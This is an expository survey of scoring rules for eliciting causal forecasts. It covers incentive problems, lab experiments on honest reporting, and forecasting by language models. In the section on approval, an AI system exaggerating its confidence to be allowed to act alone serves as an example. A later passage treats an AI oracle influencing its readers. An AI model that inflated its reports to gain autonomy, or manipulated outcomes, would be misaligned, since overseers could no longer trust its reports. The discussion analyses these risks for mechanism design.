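Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a designer who knows only a limit on the total size of the experts' interests. They prove that no finite budget can rule out manipulation if the decision responds to the forecasts at all. In their example, a city asks n experts for the chance of an extreme storm and spends ℓ times the average forecast on flood barriers. Some experts have ties to construction companies, while others own property that the barriers would devalue. If the experts' interests add up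 to at most γ per dollar spent and the city's budget for paying them is β, the worst-case error in spending is at least roughly

(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n).

Suppose an expert gains C for every dollar the city spends, and the forecast alone determines the spending. The expert's stake in each unit of the forecast is then k = Cℓ. If the test is certain, the forecast is biased by Cℓ/(2b), which the city multiplies by ℓ to produce a spending error of Cℓ²/(2b). A city that reacts twice as strongly to forecasts therefore makes four times the spending error.

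Wüthrich and colleagues also design a payment rule that comes close to this limit for a family of decision rules. It penalises errors most heavily in the range where the decision is most sensitive to the forecasts. In simulations based on Ugandan loan data, it raised a lender's profit. Adding experts also reduces the error, but with a fixed budget it gives each expert less reason to study the question.

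Bribes are easier to deal with than interests the experts already have. Suppose a construction company promises an expert a share of whatever the city spends. The company must pay that share on the whole barrier, including the part the city would have built anyway, but it gains only from the part the bribe adds. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a large enough finite budget makes bribery unprofitable, so the city can get the decision it would have made with honest forecasts.

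### When a report earns approval

An agent may want a particular decision so much that the designer should expect it to exaggerate. Lovén and Tarkoma study agents whose reports are scored and also used to decide whether they may act. For example, an AI system might state its confidence before a designer lets it carry out a task alone. In their setting, the designer can change the approval rule but not the score, and cannot charge for approval.

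In the paper's numerical example, the designer wants to approve any agent whose chance of success is at least 0.4. Approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, on a scale where it loses e² by misreporting its chance by e. If the designer approves every report of 0.4 or more, any agent with a chance of at least 0.1 can claim 0.4 without losing more than approval is worth. The designer should therefore require a report of 0.7. An agent with a 0.4 chance breaks even by claiming 0.7, because 0.3² = 0.09, and an agent with a lower chance would lose more than approval is worth.

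The designer now approves exactly the right agents, but every agent with a chance between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. This is fine for a designer who only has to decide whom to approve, but someone studying beliefs can no longer tell these agents' beliefs apart. If the probability of approval rose linearly with the report, all reports would shift by the same amount and the designer could correct them. But Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a rule is never the best one for deciding whom to approve if some rule can separate the agents perfectly.

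The designer must also know how much the agent values approval, because the right threshold depends on it. If approval were worth more than 0.36, some agents with a chance below 0.4 would gain even by claiming certainty, so no threshold would work. If the designer can deduct exactly what approval is worth to the agent from the score of an approved agent, reports become honest again, as in Boutilier's rule.

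### Agents that can change the outcome

Under the quadratic score, an agent that forecasts a 0.8 chance of good sleep scores 0.96 if the person sleeps well and 0.36 if not, so after making the forecast it wants the person to sleep well. An agent that forecasts 0.2 wants the opposite. In Savage's formula, the difference between the two scores is the slope G′(r), where r is the forecast. The graph of G curves upwards throughout for any strictly proper score, so the slope is zero, and the agent indifferent to the outcome, for at most one forecast.

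The lottery makes this worse. With a weight of $10, good sleep is worth $6 to the agent that forecast 0.8. If do(X=1) had a 0.02 chance of being drawn and the designer divides the score by that chance, good sleep is worth $300 once do(X=1) is drawn, and the agent knows that it has been drawn. That might be enough to make the agent interfere with the person's sleep, for example by hiding their coffee.

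In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a prediction market on whether a company will release a product could encourage sabotage. They call a scoring rule *principal-aligned* if it never gives the agent a reason to take an action that harms the designer. When the designer wants an event to happen, success must score at least as high as failure, whatever probability r the agent reported for success. The ordinary quadratic score violates this condition when r is below 0.5. The version that deducts 1 for failure meets it, because success always scores 2r more.

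Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, apply the same condition to software developers who predict how long a task will take and then do the work. Suppose a developer predicts 6 days and could finish in 4. If the penalty is the squared error, finishing on time costs 4 points, so the developer does better to idle for two days. For tasks that take at most 10 days, one of the rules in their family pays

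2tr − r² − 20t,

where r is the predicted time and t the actual time. The best prediction is still the average time that the developer expects. But finishing in 4 days now scores −68 and waiting until day 6 scores −84. (A fixed fee can make the totals positive.)

Shi and colleagues prove that a principal-aligned mechanism, in which no agent may profit from failure, must in the worst case pay n agents on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without this protection. In an ordinary market, one trader's stake in success can offset another's stake in failure, but in a principal-aligned mechanism the designer has to fund every stake itself. The comparison requires both mechanisms to give each agent some minimum reward for thinking. A correction published by Shi and colleagues defines this as the least an agent must gain by reporting honestly, for at least one possible belief, over any report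 it could fix in advance.

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market in which employees bet on whether a project will meet its deadline. Those who bet on success help the project, and those who bet against it hinder it. Their efforts usually cancel only in part, and the effort that cancels is wasted. With two equally cautious traders, the net effect is to help the project when the price is below one half and to harm it when the price is above.

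A principal-aligned score stops the agent from sabotaging the outcome but not from improving it, and either kind of interference is a problem when the goal is to elicit causal beliefs. An agent that expects to hide the coffee will forecast the joint effect of exercise and no coffee, rather than the effect of exercise alone. The designer has to prevent the agent from influencing the trial, for example by not revealing who is taking part.

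A public forecast can also change the outcome by itself, as in the outbreak example. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) mentions inflation as another case. The designer can prevent this effect by keeping the forecast sealed until the outcome is known.

### Forecasting the result of one's own choice

Sometimes the agent chooses the action whose result it forecasts. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people who have solved a series of problems choose between a piece rate, which pays them by how many they got right, and a tournament, which pays them by how they rank against others. The experimenter also wants to know how likely they think they are to earn at least a certain amount.

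Suppose a woman faces three brilliant opponents and is certain to earn nothing in the tournament. Under the piece rate, she thinks she is equally likely to earn $4 or $12. The experimenter asks for her chance of earning at least $10 and pays her $40 times the quadratic score. If she picks the piece rate, she expects $8 in earnings plus $30 for accuracy. If she picks the tournament, she can predict her failure perfectly and receive $40, so the payment for accuracy leads her to make the wrong choice.

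With the *Counterfactual Scoring Rule* proposed in the paper, she states what she would expect under each option, and the rule scores both answers whichever option she picks. Her accuracy payment is $70 on average either way, so she picks the piece rate for the extra $8. The rule works for any task of this kind, though the number of questions may grow with the number of actions.

However, the experimenter must be able to work out what both options would have paid. That is easy here, because the scores are known and the choice of payment doesn't change them, and it is also easy when someone chooses between two stocks. It is impossible for most interventions, because the experimenter sees the result of only one option. Dividing the score by the chance of the action, as in the first approach, avoids this problem, but a lottery must then make the choice instead of the agent at least some of the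 time.

An agent's forecast of its own actions can change what it does, even if the forecast is honest. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) show in *Predicting Own Action* that under a strictly proper score, the agent's best forecast of its own actions is self-fulfilling. The agent then acts as it forecast, partly because the score rewards it for matching its forecast.

### Attitudes to risk

A risk-averse agent dislikes the gap between the payments for success and failure, and can narrow it by reporting a probability closer to 0.5. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of its payment and it believes M1. Under the quadratic score, it reports about 0.74 for good sleep under do(X=1) instead of 0.8. It also reports about 0.26 instead of 0.2 under do(X=0), so the designer underestimates the effect the agent expects.

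The *binarized scoring rule* removes this problem by paying in lottery tickets. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) describes it in a general form. For a single probability, the designer calculates the squared error (y − r)², draws a number K uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and pays a fixed prize if the error is less than K. The agent therefore wins with probability 1 − (y − r)², which is the quadratic score, so reporting r = p gives it the best chance of winning.

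The agent either wins the prize or doesn't, so it can only improve its chance of winning. As long as it prefers winning, the curve of its utility for money doesn't matter. K must be independent of both the report and the outcome. Hossain and Okui show that the method can work even for some agents that don't maximise expected utility, but this doesn't show how real people respond to it. A designer who wants to avoid the extra lottery could use the rule in *Dual Scoring*, which limits how far an agent misreports if its risk aversion has a known limit.

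Tickets are especially useful when the designer divides scores by small chances, because a risk-averse agent undervalues rare, large payments. This division could push the chance of winning above 1, so the designer first multiplies each score by the smallest chance it will give any action. If solar has a 98 per cent chance of being chosen and wind 2 per cent, a score of S gives the agent a chance S of the prize after an investment in wind and S/49 after one in solar. The agent's overall chance of winning is 0.02 times the sum of its two expected scores. A $5,000 prize therefore gives a risk-neutral agent the same incentive as ordinary scores of up to $100 per forecast.

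The method fails if the prize is worth more to the agent after one outcome than after another. Suppose a farmer gives his crop a 0.2 chance of failing under a new irrigation scheme, and would value the prize twice as much if it failed. He does best to report

(2 × 0.2)/(2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 1/3.

Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation and cite a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can avoid it without complete knowledge of the agent's utility function. This is a serious problem for causal questions because the people who know most about an intervention are often affected by its results.

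### Hedging between forecasts

Paying in lottery tickets removes the effect of risk aversion on a single forecast, but the effect returns when the agent can win several prizes. Suppose an agent thinks that two drugs will either both work, with probability 0.8, or both fail. The designer tests both drugs and holds a separate draw for each forecast, with equal prizes, so the agent can win zero, one or two prizes. If its utility is the square root of its winnings, it does best to report about 0.72 for each drug. Reporting 0.72 instead of 0.8 lowers its chance of winning both prizes if the drugs work, but raises its chance of winning at least one if they fail.

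If the designer pays for only one of the two forecasts, chosen at random, the agent can't use one prize to hedge against the other. Its chance of winning is the average of its chances on the two forecasts, which it maximises by reporting 0.8 for both. A designer who carries out only one randomly drawn intervention prevents this hedging automatically. The agent may still hedge against risks outside the scheme. For example, an investor who owns shares in a solar company might understate solar's chances to receive more money if the shares fall.

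### Paying the agent to learn

A strictly proper score also rewards learning. An honest agent's expected score is G(p), whose graph curves upwards, so learning something that moves p up or down raises the agent's expected score on average. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* treats scores as contracts that pay an expert to gather information.

The designer has to pay enough to make research worthwhile for the agent. Suppose the agent gives an intervention an even chance of working. Research would cost it $20 and have a 50 per cent chance of revealing the answer, and would otherwise reveal nothing. Under a quadratic score worth up to B, the agent expects to earn 0.75B without research and 0.875B with it, before subtracting the cost of the research. The research is worthwhile only if the difference, 0.125B, is at least $20, so B must be at least $160.

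*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Hartline, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that a simple bet gives the strongest incentive to learn about a single question. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives the smallest budget for cases like this one as twice the cost of the research divided by its chance of success, or $80 here. The designer pays $80 for a correct yes or no, nothing for a wrong one, and $40 for "don't know". Without research, the agent expects $40 whatever it says. With research, it expects $60, and the extra $20 just covers the cost of the research.

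However, the bet reveals less about the agent's beliefs, because an agent that gives the intervention a 0.6 chance and one that gives it a 0.9 chance would both answer yes. A designer who wants their probabilities has to use something like the quadratic score and pay more for the same research.

All these amounts assume that the intervention is sure to be tested. If the designer tests it with probability 0.02 and pays only when it is tested, the minimum rises from $80 to $4,000 for the bet and from $160 to $8,000 for the quadratic score. Hartline, Li and colleagues find that, with several similar questions, it is best to score the one on which the agent has learned the most surprising thing. A designer who chooses what to test at random, regardless of the reports, can't do this, because they may test a different question.

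A researcher who wants to measure beliefs people already hold has the opposite problem, because large rewards may lead people to look up the answer. In this example, the researcher should keep the top quadratic score below $160.

### Trusting the draw

An agent responds to how likely it thinks an intervention is, which may differ from the chance the designer announces. Suppose the designer divides the gym owner's score by the announced chance of 0.02, but the owner suspects that the designer will ignore half the draws that require exercise. The owner then believes the chance is only 0.01, so the expected penalty for exaggeration is half what the designer intended, and the bias doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

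If the agent has no outside stake, a fixed doubt of this kind weakens the incentive to be honest but doesn't change the best report. The best report can change if the agent thinks it will affect whether the designer honours the draw. Suppose an expert gives wind a 2/5 chance of profit, and suspects that the company will refuse to build a wind farm if the forecast is below 1/2. The expert expects to earn nothing from an honest wind forecast but 0.75 from reporting 1/2, because dividing the score by the announced chance cancels that chance. If the company instead pays a fixed fee and deducts for errors, the expert would rather it refused, and can safely report anything below 1/2.

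An agent may also doubt that the draw is independent. If the agent in the advertising example suspects that the manager only pretends to toss a coin, it will honestly report its conditional forecasts instead of its effect forecasts.

The designer can reduce these doubts by using a chance device that the agent can check. For example, the designer could announce, before collecting forecasts, that the winning numbers of a future public lottery will determine the intervention. The same numbers could supply K for the binarized rule. An outside party can hold the money and confirm that the designer carried out the intervention.

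A good record also helps, but it takes a long time to build when the chances are small. An honest lottery that gives an action a 2 per cent chance in each draw will go 149 draws without picking it about 5 per cent of the time.

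## How people and language models forecast effects in practice

The proofs in earlier sections assume that agents work out which report has the highest expected score and then make that report. To test this, experimenters have to know what the participants believe, so they usually tell participants a probability and then ask them to report it.

### Asking for a known probability

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, recruited about 60 undergraduates for each version of a task. In each of ten rounds, a random draw picked either a red urn or a blue urn. Participants learned the chance that it had picked red, then reported how likely red was. They were paid under the binarized rule, so their score set their chance of winning an $8 prize. Everyone read that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning. The versions differed in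 what else participants learned about the payment.

| Information about the payment | Reports that differed from the known probability |
|---|---|
| Only that honesty gives the best chance | 21.7% |
| The same, plus a description of the procedure without numbers | 24.5% |
| The chances of winning for every possible answer, plus a calculator | 32.5% |
| The chances of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% |

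Knowing the exact incentives almost doubled the rate of false reports, and those reports tended towards 50 per cent. When the known probability was not 50 per cent, 54 per cent of the false reports from participants who knew the incentives lay between it and 50 per cent, while 33 per cent lay between it and the nearer extreme (0 or 100 per cent). Participants who knew only that honesty was best did not show this tendency.

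In another version, participants began without the numbers but saw after each round the chances of winning their answers had earned. Although the incentives were meant to keep them honest, participants learned from this feedback to misreport, and false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

People may shade their reports towards 50–50 because doing so barely lowers their overall chance of winning. As in the earlier menu of bets, someone who gives red a 0.8 chance but reports 0.7 loses very little. The chance of winning rises by 15 points if the urn is blue and falls by 5 if it is red, which looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. The calculator, which combined the two chances, removed the pull towards the centre. Some participants may also have wanted a decent chance of winning whichever urn it was.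 One wrote that staying at 50–50 secured a 75 per cent chance either way. However, measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

Danz and colleagues then removed the belief question. They told people the probability and asked them to choose from the scoring rule's menu of winning chances. Most failed to pick the best option. The experiment tests the assumption, used in proofs about scoring rules, that agents choose the report with the highest expected payment.

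Reporting probabilities too close to 0.5 would make causal effects look smaller. Danz and colleagues estimate that when people were told a probability was 0.2 or 0.8, their reports moved on average 29 per cent of the way to 0.5. If believers in M1, who think exercise causes good sleep, did the same, they would report about 0.71 with exercise instead of 0.8, and 0.29 without it instead of 0.2. The designer would see an effect of 0.43 instead of 0.6. Believers in M2, who think good sleep causes exercise, would still report 0.5 both times, so this bias would shrink an effect but not create one.

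Giving participants the payment details can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with 142 students. When students weren't given the details, men rated their own chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women rated theirs. When students were given them, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

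Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre, which makes an error in the analysis less likely but adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment in which people at a conference would forecast outcomes of the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate. Lehmann hoped for 140 participants but got eight, too few to settle the question. The registry entry lists no paper.

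### The defence of scoring rules

Asking people for a number they have just read may make them suspicious, so a wrong answer could reflect distrust or confusion rather than a response to incentives. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, looked for more direct evidence. They had pairs of participants from Ohio State University's subject pool agree on answers in a chat window, then searched the chats for the pairs' beliefs and any plans to report something else. Participants also answered alone.

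Healy and Kagel compared the binarized rule with a *price list*. Row 30, for example, offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and a 30 per cent chance of $8. Somebody who gives the event a 0.6 chance should bet on it up to about row 60 and take the fixed chance after that. The experimenter draws one row at random and carries out the choice made there. Because participants only pick the option they prefer in each row and never have to combine two chances of winning, Healy and Kagel can prove that the list needs weaker assumptions than the binarized rule. Its disadvantage is that a small misreport lowers expected earnings by only half as much as under the binarized rule.

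On easy questions almost everybody told the truth. The table shows the share of correct answers from people working alone.

| Question | Binarized rule | Price list | No payment details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of red from a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20 | 96.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Chance of heads | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.7% |

The coders found that 8 of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule at some point reported something other than the belief they had stated in the chat, compared with 3 of 61 with the price list. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, counts only one such pair for each method, so the figures depend heavily on how readers interpret the chats. The pairs made many errors on harder questions, but judging by the chats, this was apparently because they were confused. After one informative draw from an urn, between 54 and 73 per cent of pairs gave the wrong probability, and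 the group without payment details did worst.

Healy and Kagel also gave 60 people the linear rule, which rewards false claims of certainty, but about 90 per cent of individuals and every pair still gave the correct 60 per cent for the jar. Healy and Kagel suggest that people dislike lying and give little thought to incentives, which would help explain the honest answers. This weakens the case for scoring rules, because if people tell the truth even when a rule rewards lying, their honesty under a proper rule is poor evidence that the rule caused it.

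The two laboratories' tasks differed in many ways. For example, the Pittsburgh participants clicked on a slider, while Healy and Kagel's typed a number. Healy followed up with an online experiment of about 100 people per version. It changed the participants, the interface and the size of the payments together, so Healy calls it a "robust replication" rather than an exact one, and it can't show which difference matters.

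The two sides give similar practical advice. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the method in the instructions, keeping the payment details off the decision screen, and telling people that honest reports earn the most. Danz and colleagues found relatively few false reports when they did much the same, though they are uneasy about relying on incentives that participants don't understand.

### Paying for accuracy or simply asking

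The cheapest way to elicit forecasts is not to pay for accuracy. Among methods that do pay, the binarized rule has some support. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) repeated an experiment by Hossain and Okui with different people in each group, and again found that the binarized rule did better than the ordinary quadratic score.

In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) randomly assigned 470 American online workers to a flat fee, the binarized rule or BDM, a relative of the price list. When the questions had known probabilities, such as the chance of a die roll, average accuracy was the same in all three groups, although less educated participants did better with incentives. When people judged whether factual statements were true, or how many others would know, those with incentives gave fewer answers of exactly 50 per cent. Burdea and Woon think incentives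 made people stop and form an opinion.

This result can be reconciled with that of Danz and colleagues, whose participants drifted towards 50 per cent when they knew the incentives. Danz and colleagues paid everybody for accuracy and varied only the explanation of the incentives, while Burdea and Woon compared payment for accuracy with a flat fee. The prospect of a reward could encourage people to think, and seeing a table of payoffs could then lead them to hedge.

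Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that participants made larger errors under the binarized rule than when they were simply asked for their beliefs. BDM also reduced accuracy, though by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort. People who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under BDM, but not under the binarized rule.

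These experiments test a single forecast about an event whose outcome will be observed anyway. Choosing an intervention at random would add a second lottery, and dividing scores by small selection probabilities would produce payments that few people could check in their heads. If a table of winning chances already distorts reports about an urn, designers have reason to keep payments for causal forecasts as simple as possible, for example by making every intervention equally likely.

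### Do people distinguish seeing from doing?

In *Causal Reasoning in a Prediction Task with Hidden Causes*, Ortega, Lee and Stocker used a betting game to test whether people have the causal beliefs that the method tries to measure. In each round, a ball came out of one of two boxes, and a hidden cause influenced its colour. When the game picked the box, the hidden cause influenced that choice too, so the box was a clue to the cause. In about half of the rounds the player picked the box, so it gave no clue. Players should therefore bet differently on the same box depending on who picked it.

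Players divided a bet between red and white, and lost an amount set by the logarithmic score. After two training games they played 40 blocks of ten rounds. Each block began with a budget, and anyone who used it up had to repeat the block. Four of the five players bet as the correct causal model predicts from the start of the main game. The fifth treated every round as if the player had chosen the box.

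A player could also have done well by learning four separate frequencies, one for each box and each way of picking it, without any idea of cause and effect. That should have taken longer, so the early success is some evidence against this explanation. But results from five players can show only that some people separate seeing from doing, not how many do. A player whose budget is nearly gone may also bet to survive the block, which doesn't always mean reporting a true probability.

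Other researchers have asked people about causal structure without using bets. In a 2025 online experiment, cognitive scientists showed 226 people labelled diagrams of a desk lamp, a wall lamp, a torch and a kerosene lamp. One group drew arrows between the parts. The other answered questions about interventions, such as whether the bulb would still give light if somebody removed the outlet. The researchers turned these answers into a graph and compared both groups' graphs with how the lamps work.

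| Average over the four lamps | Drawing | Questions about interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true arrows that people reported | 54% | 75% |
| Share of absent arrows that people reported | 12% | 18% |

The questions led people to report more arrows, both true and false, but the gain in true ones was large enough that people told real links from imagined ones better on every lamp. This supports asking about interventions one at a time. However, the number of questions grows with the square of the number of parts, and the procedure deletes a direct arrow whenever it finds an indirect path. That is harmless for these lamps, but it would misrepresent Cara's belief that exercise affects alertness both directly and through sleep.

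The comparison also measures how well people understand lamps more than how closely their drawings match their beliefs. Someone who misunderstands a kerosene lamp and draws that misunderstanding perfectly counts as making an error.

Ambuehl and Huang's experiment addresses beliefs more directly. In it, an action can appear to cause an outcome that it doesn't affect. Participants play 80 rounds in each environment, draw a graph, and state how much one variable affects another, in some cases with the third held fixed. According to the *Analysis Plan for “Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions”*, Ambuehl and Huang will check the answers against one another and against the truth. For example, a participant who thinks that A affects Y only through X should say that A has no effect once X is fixed. If no single graph fits the answers, Ambuehl and Huang will test whether a mixture of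 graphs does.

This would test whether forecasts come from a causal model, which every attempt to reconstruct such a model from forecasts assumes. Ambuehl and Huang also plan a control in which the action does affect the outcome but the data look the same to someone using the mistaken graph. If people fit the wrong graph to what they see, they should behave the same way in both versions. The study was due to end in September 2026, and its registry entry, last updated in June, contains no results. Participants in online experiments may now use language models to answer, so Ambuehl and Huang exclude anyone who correctly states the size of the largest sporadic simple group, a fact from advanced algebra that most people don't know but a language model can supply.

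List (2026), in *Causal Literacy*, has registered a field experiment on whether money or social visibility improves causal reasoning. Because the experiment covers errors such as confounding and reverse causation, it would show whether incentives help people form better causal beliefs, not just report the ones they have.

### Forecasts of randomised trials

Forecasts of randomised trials come closest to the full method. Researchers assign participants to treatments at random and give every treatment to at least one participant, so every forecast can be scored without an extra lottery or division by small probabilities.

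For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 different incentives and messages would change people's effort in a typing task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Experts with higher academic rank or more citations did not forecast more accurately.

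In another study, forecasters did badly. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 programmes intended to make 61,293 members of an American gym chain exercise more. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. The forecasters in both studies faced the same kind of question, so accurate forecasts in one field don't guarantee accurate forecasts in another.

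The format of the question can affect forecasts too. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected forecasts for three trials that a journal had provisionally accepted before anyone knew the results. They randomly varied the size of the reference values, the units, whether people typed a number or used a slider, and how far the slider extended. Most of these changes made little difference, but a wider slider produced higher forecasts. Someone with a definite number in mind should give the same answer on any slider that includes it, so at least some forecasters seem to have based their answers partly on the scale. A strictly proper score can't remove this influence if the forecaster has no settled belief to report.

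A study registered in 2022 was designed to test whether paying people for accuracy improves their forecasts of measured treatment effects. It planned to collect at least 1,500 forecasts and to pay a randomly chosen group of forecasters for accuracy. An early plan also compared sliders with typed answers, but the researcher dropped that part a week later.

### Forecasts by language models

Language models can forecast the results of many experiments for little money. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), used OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. They asked the model to answer each version of the survey as participants with various backgrounds would, and used the difference between the simulated groups as the forecast. These forecasts had a correlation of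 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the model's training data.

A high correlation shows that the model put the effects in roughly the right order. The correlation would be just as high if every forecast were twice as large as it should be, an error that a quadratic score would penalise. The designer also infers each effect from the model's simulated answers, and the same model might state a different effect if asked directly.

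Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which would score better on standard tests. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained for the task and could search for papers was right 77 per cent of the time on ideas published after its original training data ended. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64 per cent, against 49 per cent for human experts. Models without this training did no better than chance. These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The difference between trained and untrained models is more informative, because it suggests that a model's predictions without such training may understate what it could learn to predict.

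### Why accuracy does not establish honesty

Suppose a trial finds that exercise gives people a 0.8 chance of good sleep, and a forecaster had said 0.7. If t is the measured chance, p the forecaster's belief and r the report, the error is

r − t = (r − p) + (p − t).

The first term is misreporting and the second is ignorance. The urn experiments make the second term zero by telling people the probability, so only misreporting or misunderstanding remains. A trial measures only the sum of the two terms. A forecaster who reports 0.7 may believe it, or may believe 0.8 and shade the answer towards the centre. Even a perfect forecast of 0.8 doesn't prove that the forecaster was honest or well informed, because they may have believed 0.9 and shaded it to 0.8.

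People who forecast better when paid may be reporting their beliefs more honestly or thinking harder, so varying the payment doesn't separate the two effects. The evidence on accuracy is therefore much better than the evidence on honesty. Groups of experts and language models have predicted some sets of experimental results well, but no experiment described here shows that scoring made people report their causal beliefs more truthfully.

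Besides asking people what they believe, researchers can look for the belief's effects on their choices. Burdea and Woon note that in laboratory studies, beliefs elicited with proper scores predicted people's own later choices better than unpaid answers did, though they were no more accurate. This is some evidence that scoring elicits the beliefs people act on. A designer could test causal forecasts in the same way, by checking whether people who predict that exercise will greatly improve their sleep will give up more in order to exercise. The designer would also need to find out how much those people want to sleep well.

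## Interventions and variables that cannot be tested

A hospital will not withhold insulin from diabetics to score a forecast, and no government can change last year's interest rates. In other cases the designer can carry out the intervention but never sees the outcome, or sees it too late to pay anyone. A score can't directly reward honest answers to questions about these interventions. The designer has to infer the answers from forecasts that can be tested, or find them another way.

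### Forecasts with no chance of a test

If an intervention has no chance of being drawn, every forecast for it earns the agent the same expected score. No other payment scheme can fix this, because the agent's belief about that intervention doesn't affect what it expects to earn. If the designer paid more for low forecasts, for example, every agent would report a low number, whatever it believed.

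Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that any positive chance of a test makes honesty optimal again. The relevant chance is the one the agent assigns when it reports. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a mechanism in which several agents report at the same time and a fixed rule then determines the decision. No agent knows what the others will report, so each must allow for every possible decision, and honesty can be strictly optimal without a lottery. The mechanism doesn't help if everybody knows that the designer will refuse an intervention whatever the agents report.

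Game theorists face the same difficulty when they ask what a player would do in a situation that never arises. Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, gives the example of Ann, who can leave a game at the start or stay and play a round with Bob. If Ann leaves, a bet on Bob's move in that round never pays out, so it gives her "no real incentives". Siniscalchi solves this by asking both players for a complete plan, rewarding them for keeping to it, and settling Ann's bet on Bob's stated plan. The proof assumes that players treat every situation as possible, however unlikely, so Bob has a reason to plan properly for a round he doesn't expect.

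A designer who asks about a drug can't settle bets this way, because a drug has no plan to state. But an agent of the kind Siniscalchi describes would still answer honestly, since honesty improves its expected score in the unlikely event of a test and makes no difference otherwise. Even a slight outside interest would outweigh this motive, because the gym owner's bias, k/(2bq), grows without limit as q approaches zero.

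*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an AI system that only answers questions. A random device sometimes erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the system is rewarded only in those cases, so it can't gain by influencing its readers. But asking it whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer is erased.

Sometimes a prediction can be tested, but one of the possible outcomes would prevent payment. In Lehmann's example, an expert estimates a company's risk of bankruptcy, and the company pays the expert once the outcome is known. The expert collects nothing if the company goes bankrupt, so the best report is zero, whatever the true risk. An outside party could hold the money, but this would not help if the question is whether some action would cause a global catastrophe.

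Scoring the agent against a proxy, such as other agents' reports, removes the need for a test but adds assumptions about the proxy. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms for unverifiable reports, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet, mainly because participants can't understand them. One of the more promising is reciprocal scoring, which rewards a group for forecasting another group's median answer. Its inventors used it to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

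### Deriving an untested effect from tested ones

Suppose a health agency wants to know how likely a person is to avoid a disease for five years after receiving a new vaccine. It has to decide and pay its expert this year, so it can't score the expert's five-year forecast. But it can find out within weeks whether the vaccine produces antibodies, and an older trial, in which doctors injected antibodies into randomly chosen people, will report its five-year results next month. The agency can therefore score forecasts for both steps, from vaccine to antibodies and from antibodies to avoiding the disease.

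Let X=1 if a person receives the vaccine, Z=1 if the person has antibodies, and Y=1 if the person avoids the disease. The expert gives Z=1 a 0.9 chance under do(X=1). The expert also gives Y=1 a 0.7 chance under do(Z=1) and a 0.2 chance under do(Z=0). If X affects Y only through Z, and Z and Y share no hidden cause, the agency can use a formula that appears in a derivation by Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. It multiplies the chance of each value of Z under do(X=1) by the chance of Y=1 when somebody sets Z to that value, and adds the results:

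P(Y=1) under do(X=1) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

The second step doesn't always need an experiment. *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2018) shows that when an experiment measured an intermediate variable instead of the outcome of interest, ordinary observations can connect the two for some causal graphs. In those cases, the agency could ask the expert how often people who already have antibodies stay healthy, and score the answer against existing records that the expert hasn't seen.

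The agency can find out what the expert believes about the vaccine only if the expert also believes the assumed structure, even if the structure is true and the agency believes it. Suppose the expert thinks the vaccine also weakens the immune system in a way that antibodies don't reveal, and so puts a vaccinated person's chance of avoiding the disease at only 0.4. The expert's honest forecasts for the two steps don't change, so the agency will still calculate 0.65 and wrongly attribute that belief to the expert.

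How much the agency can infer without the full structure depends on which assumption it drops. If the expert thinks that hidden causes may link Z and Y, but that the vaccine works only through antibodies, the agency can still infer from the two steps that the answer is between 0.6 and 0.8. The vaccine fails in a tenth of people, and the answer is 0.6 if all of them would have needed antibodies to stay healthy. If the expert thinks the vaccine might also act directly on Y, the answer could be anything from 0 to 1.

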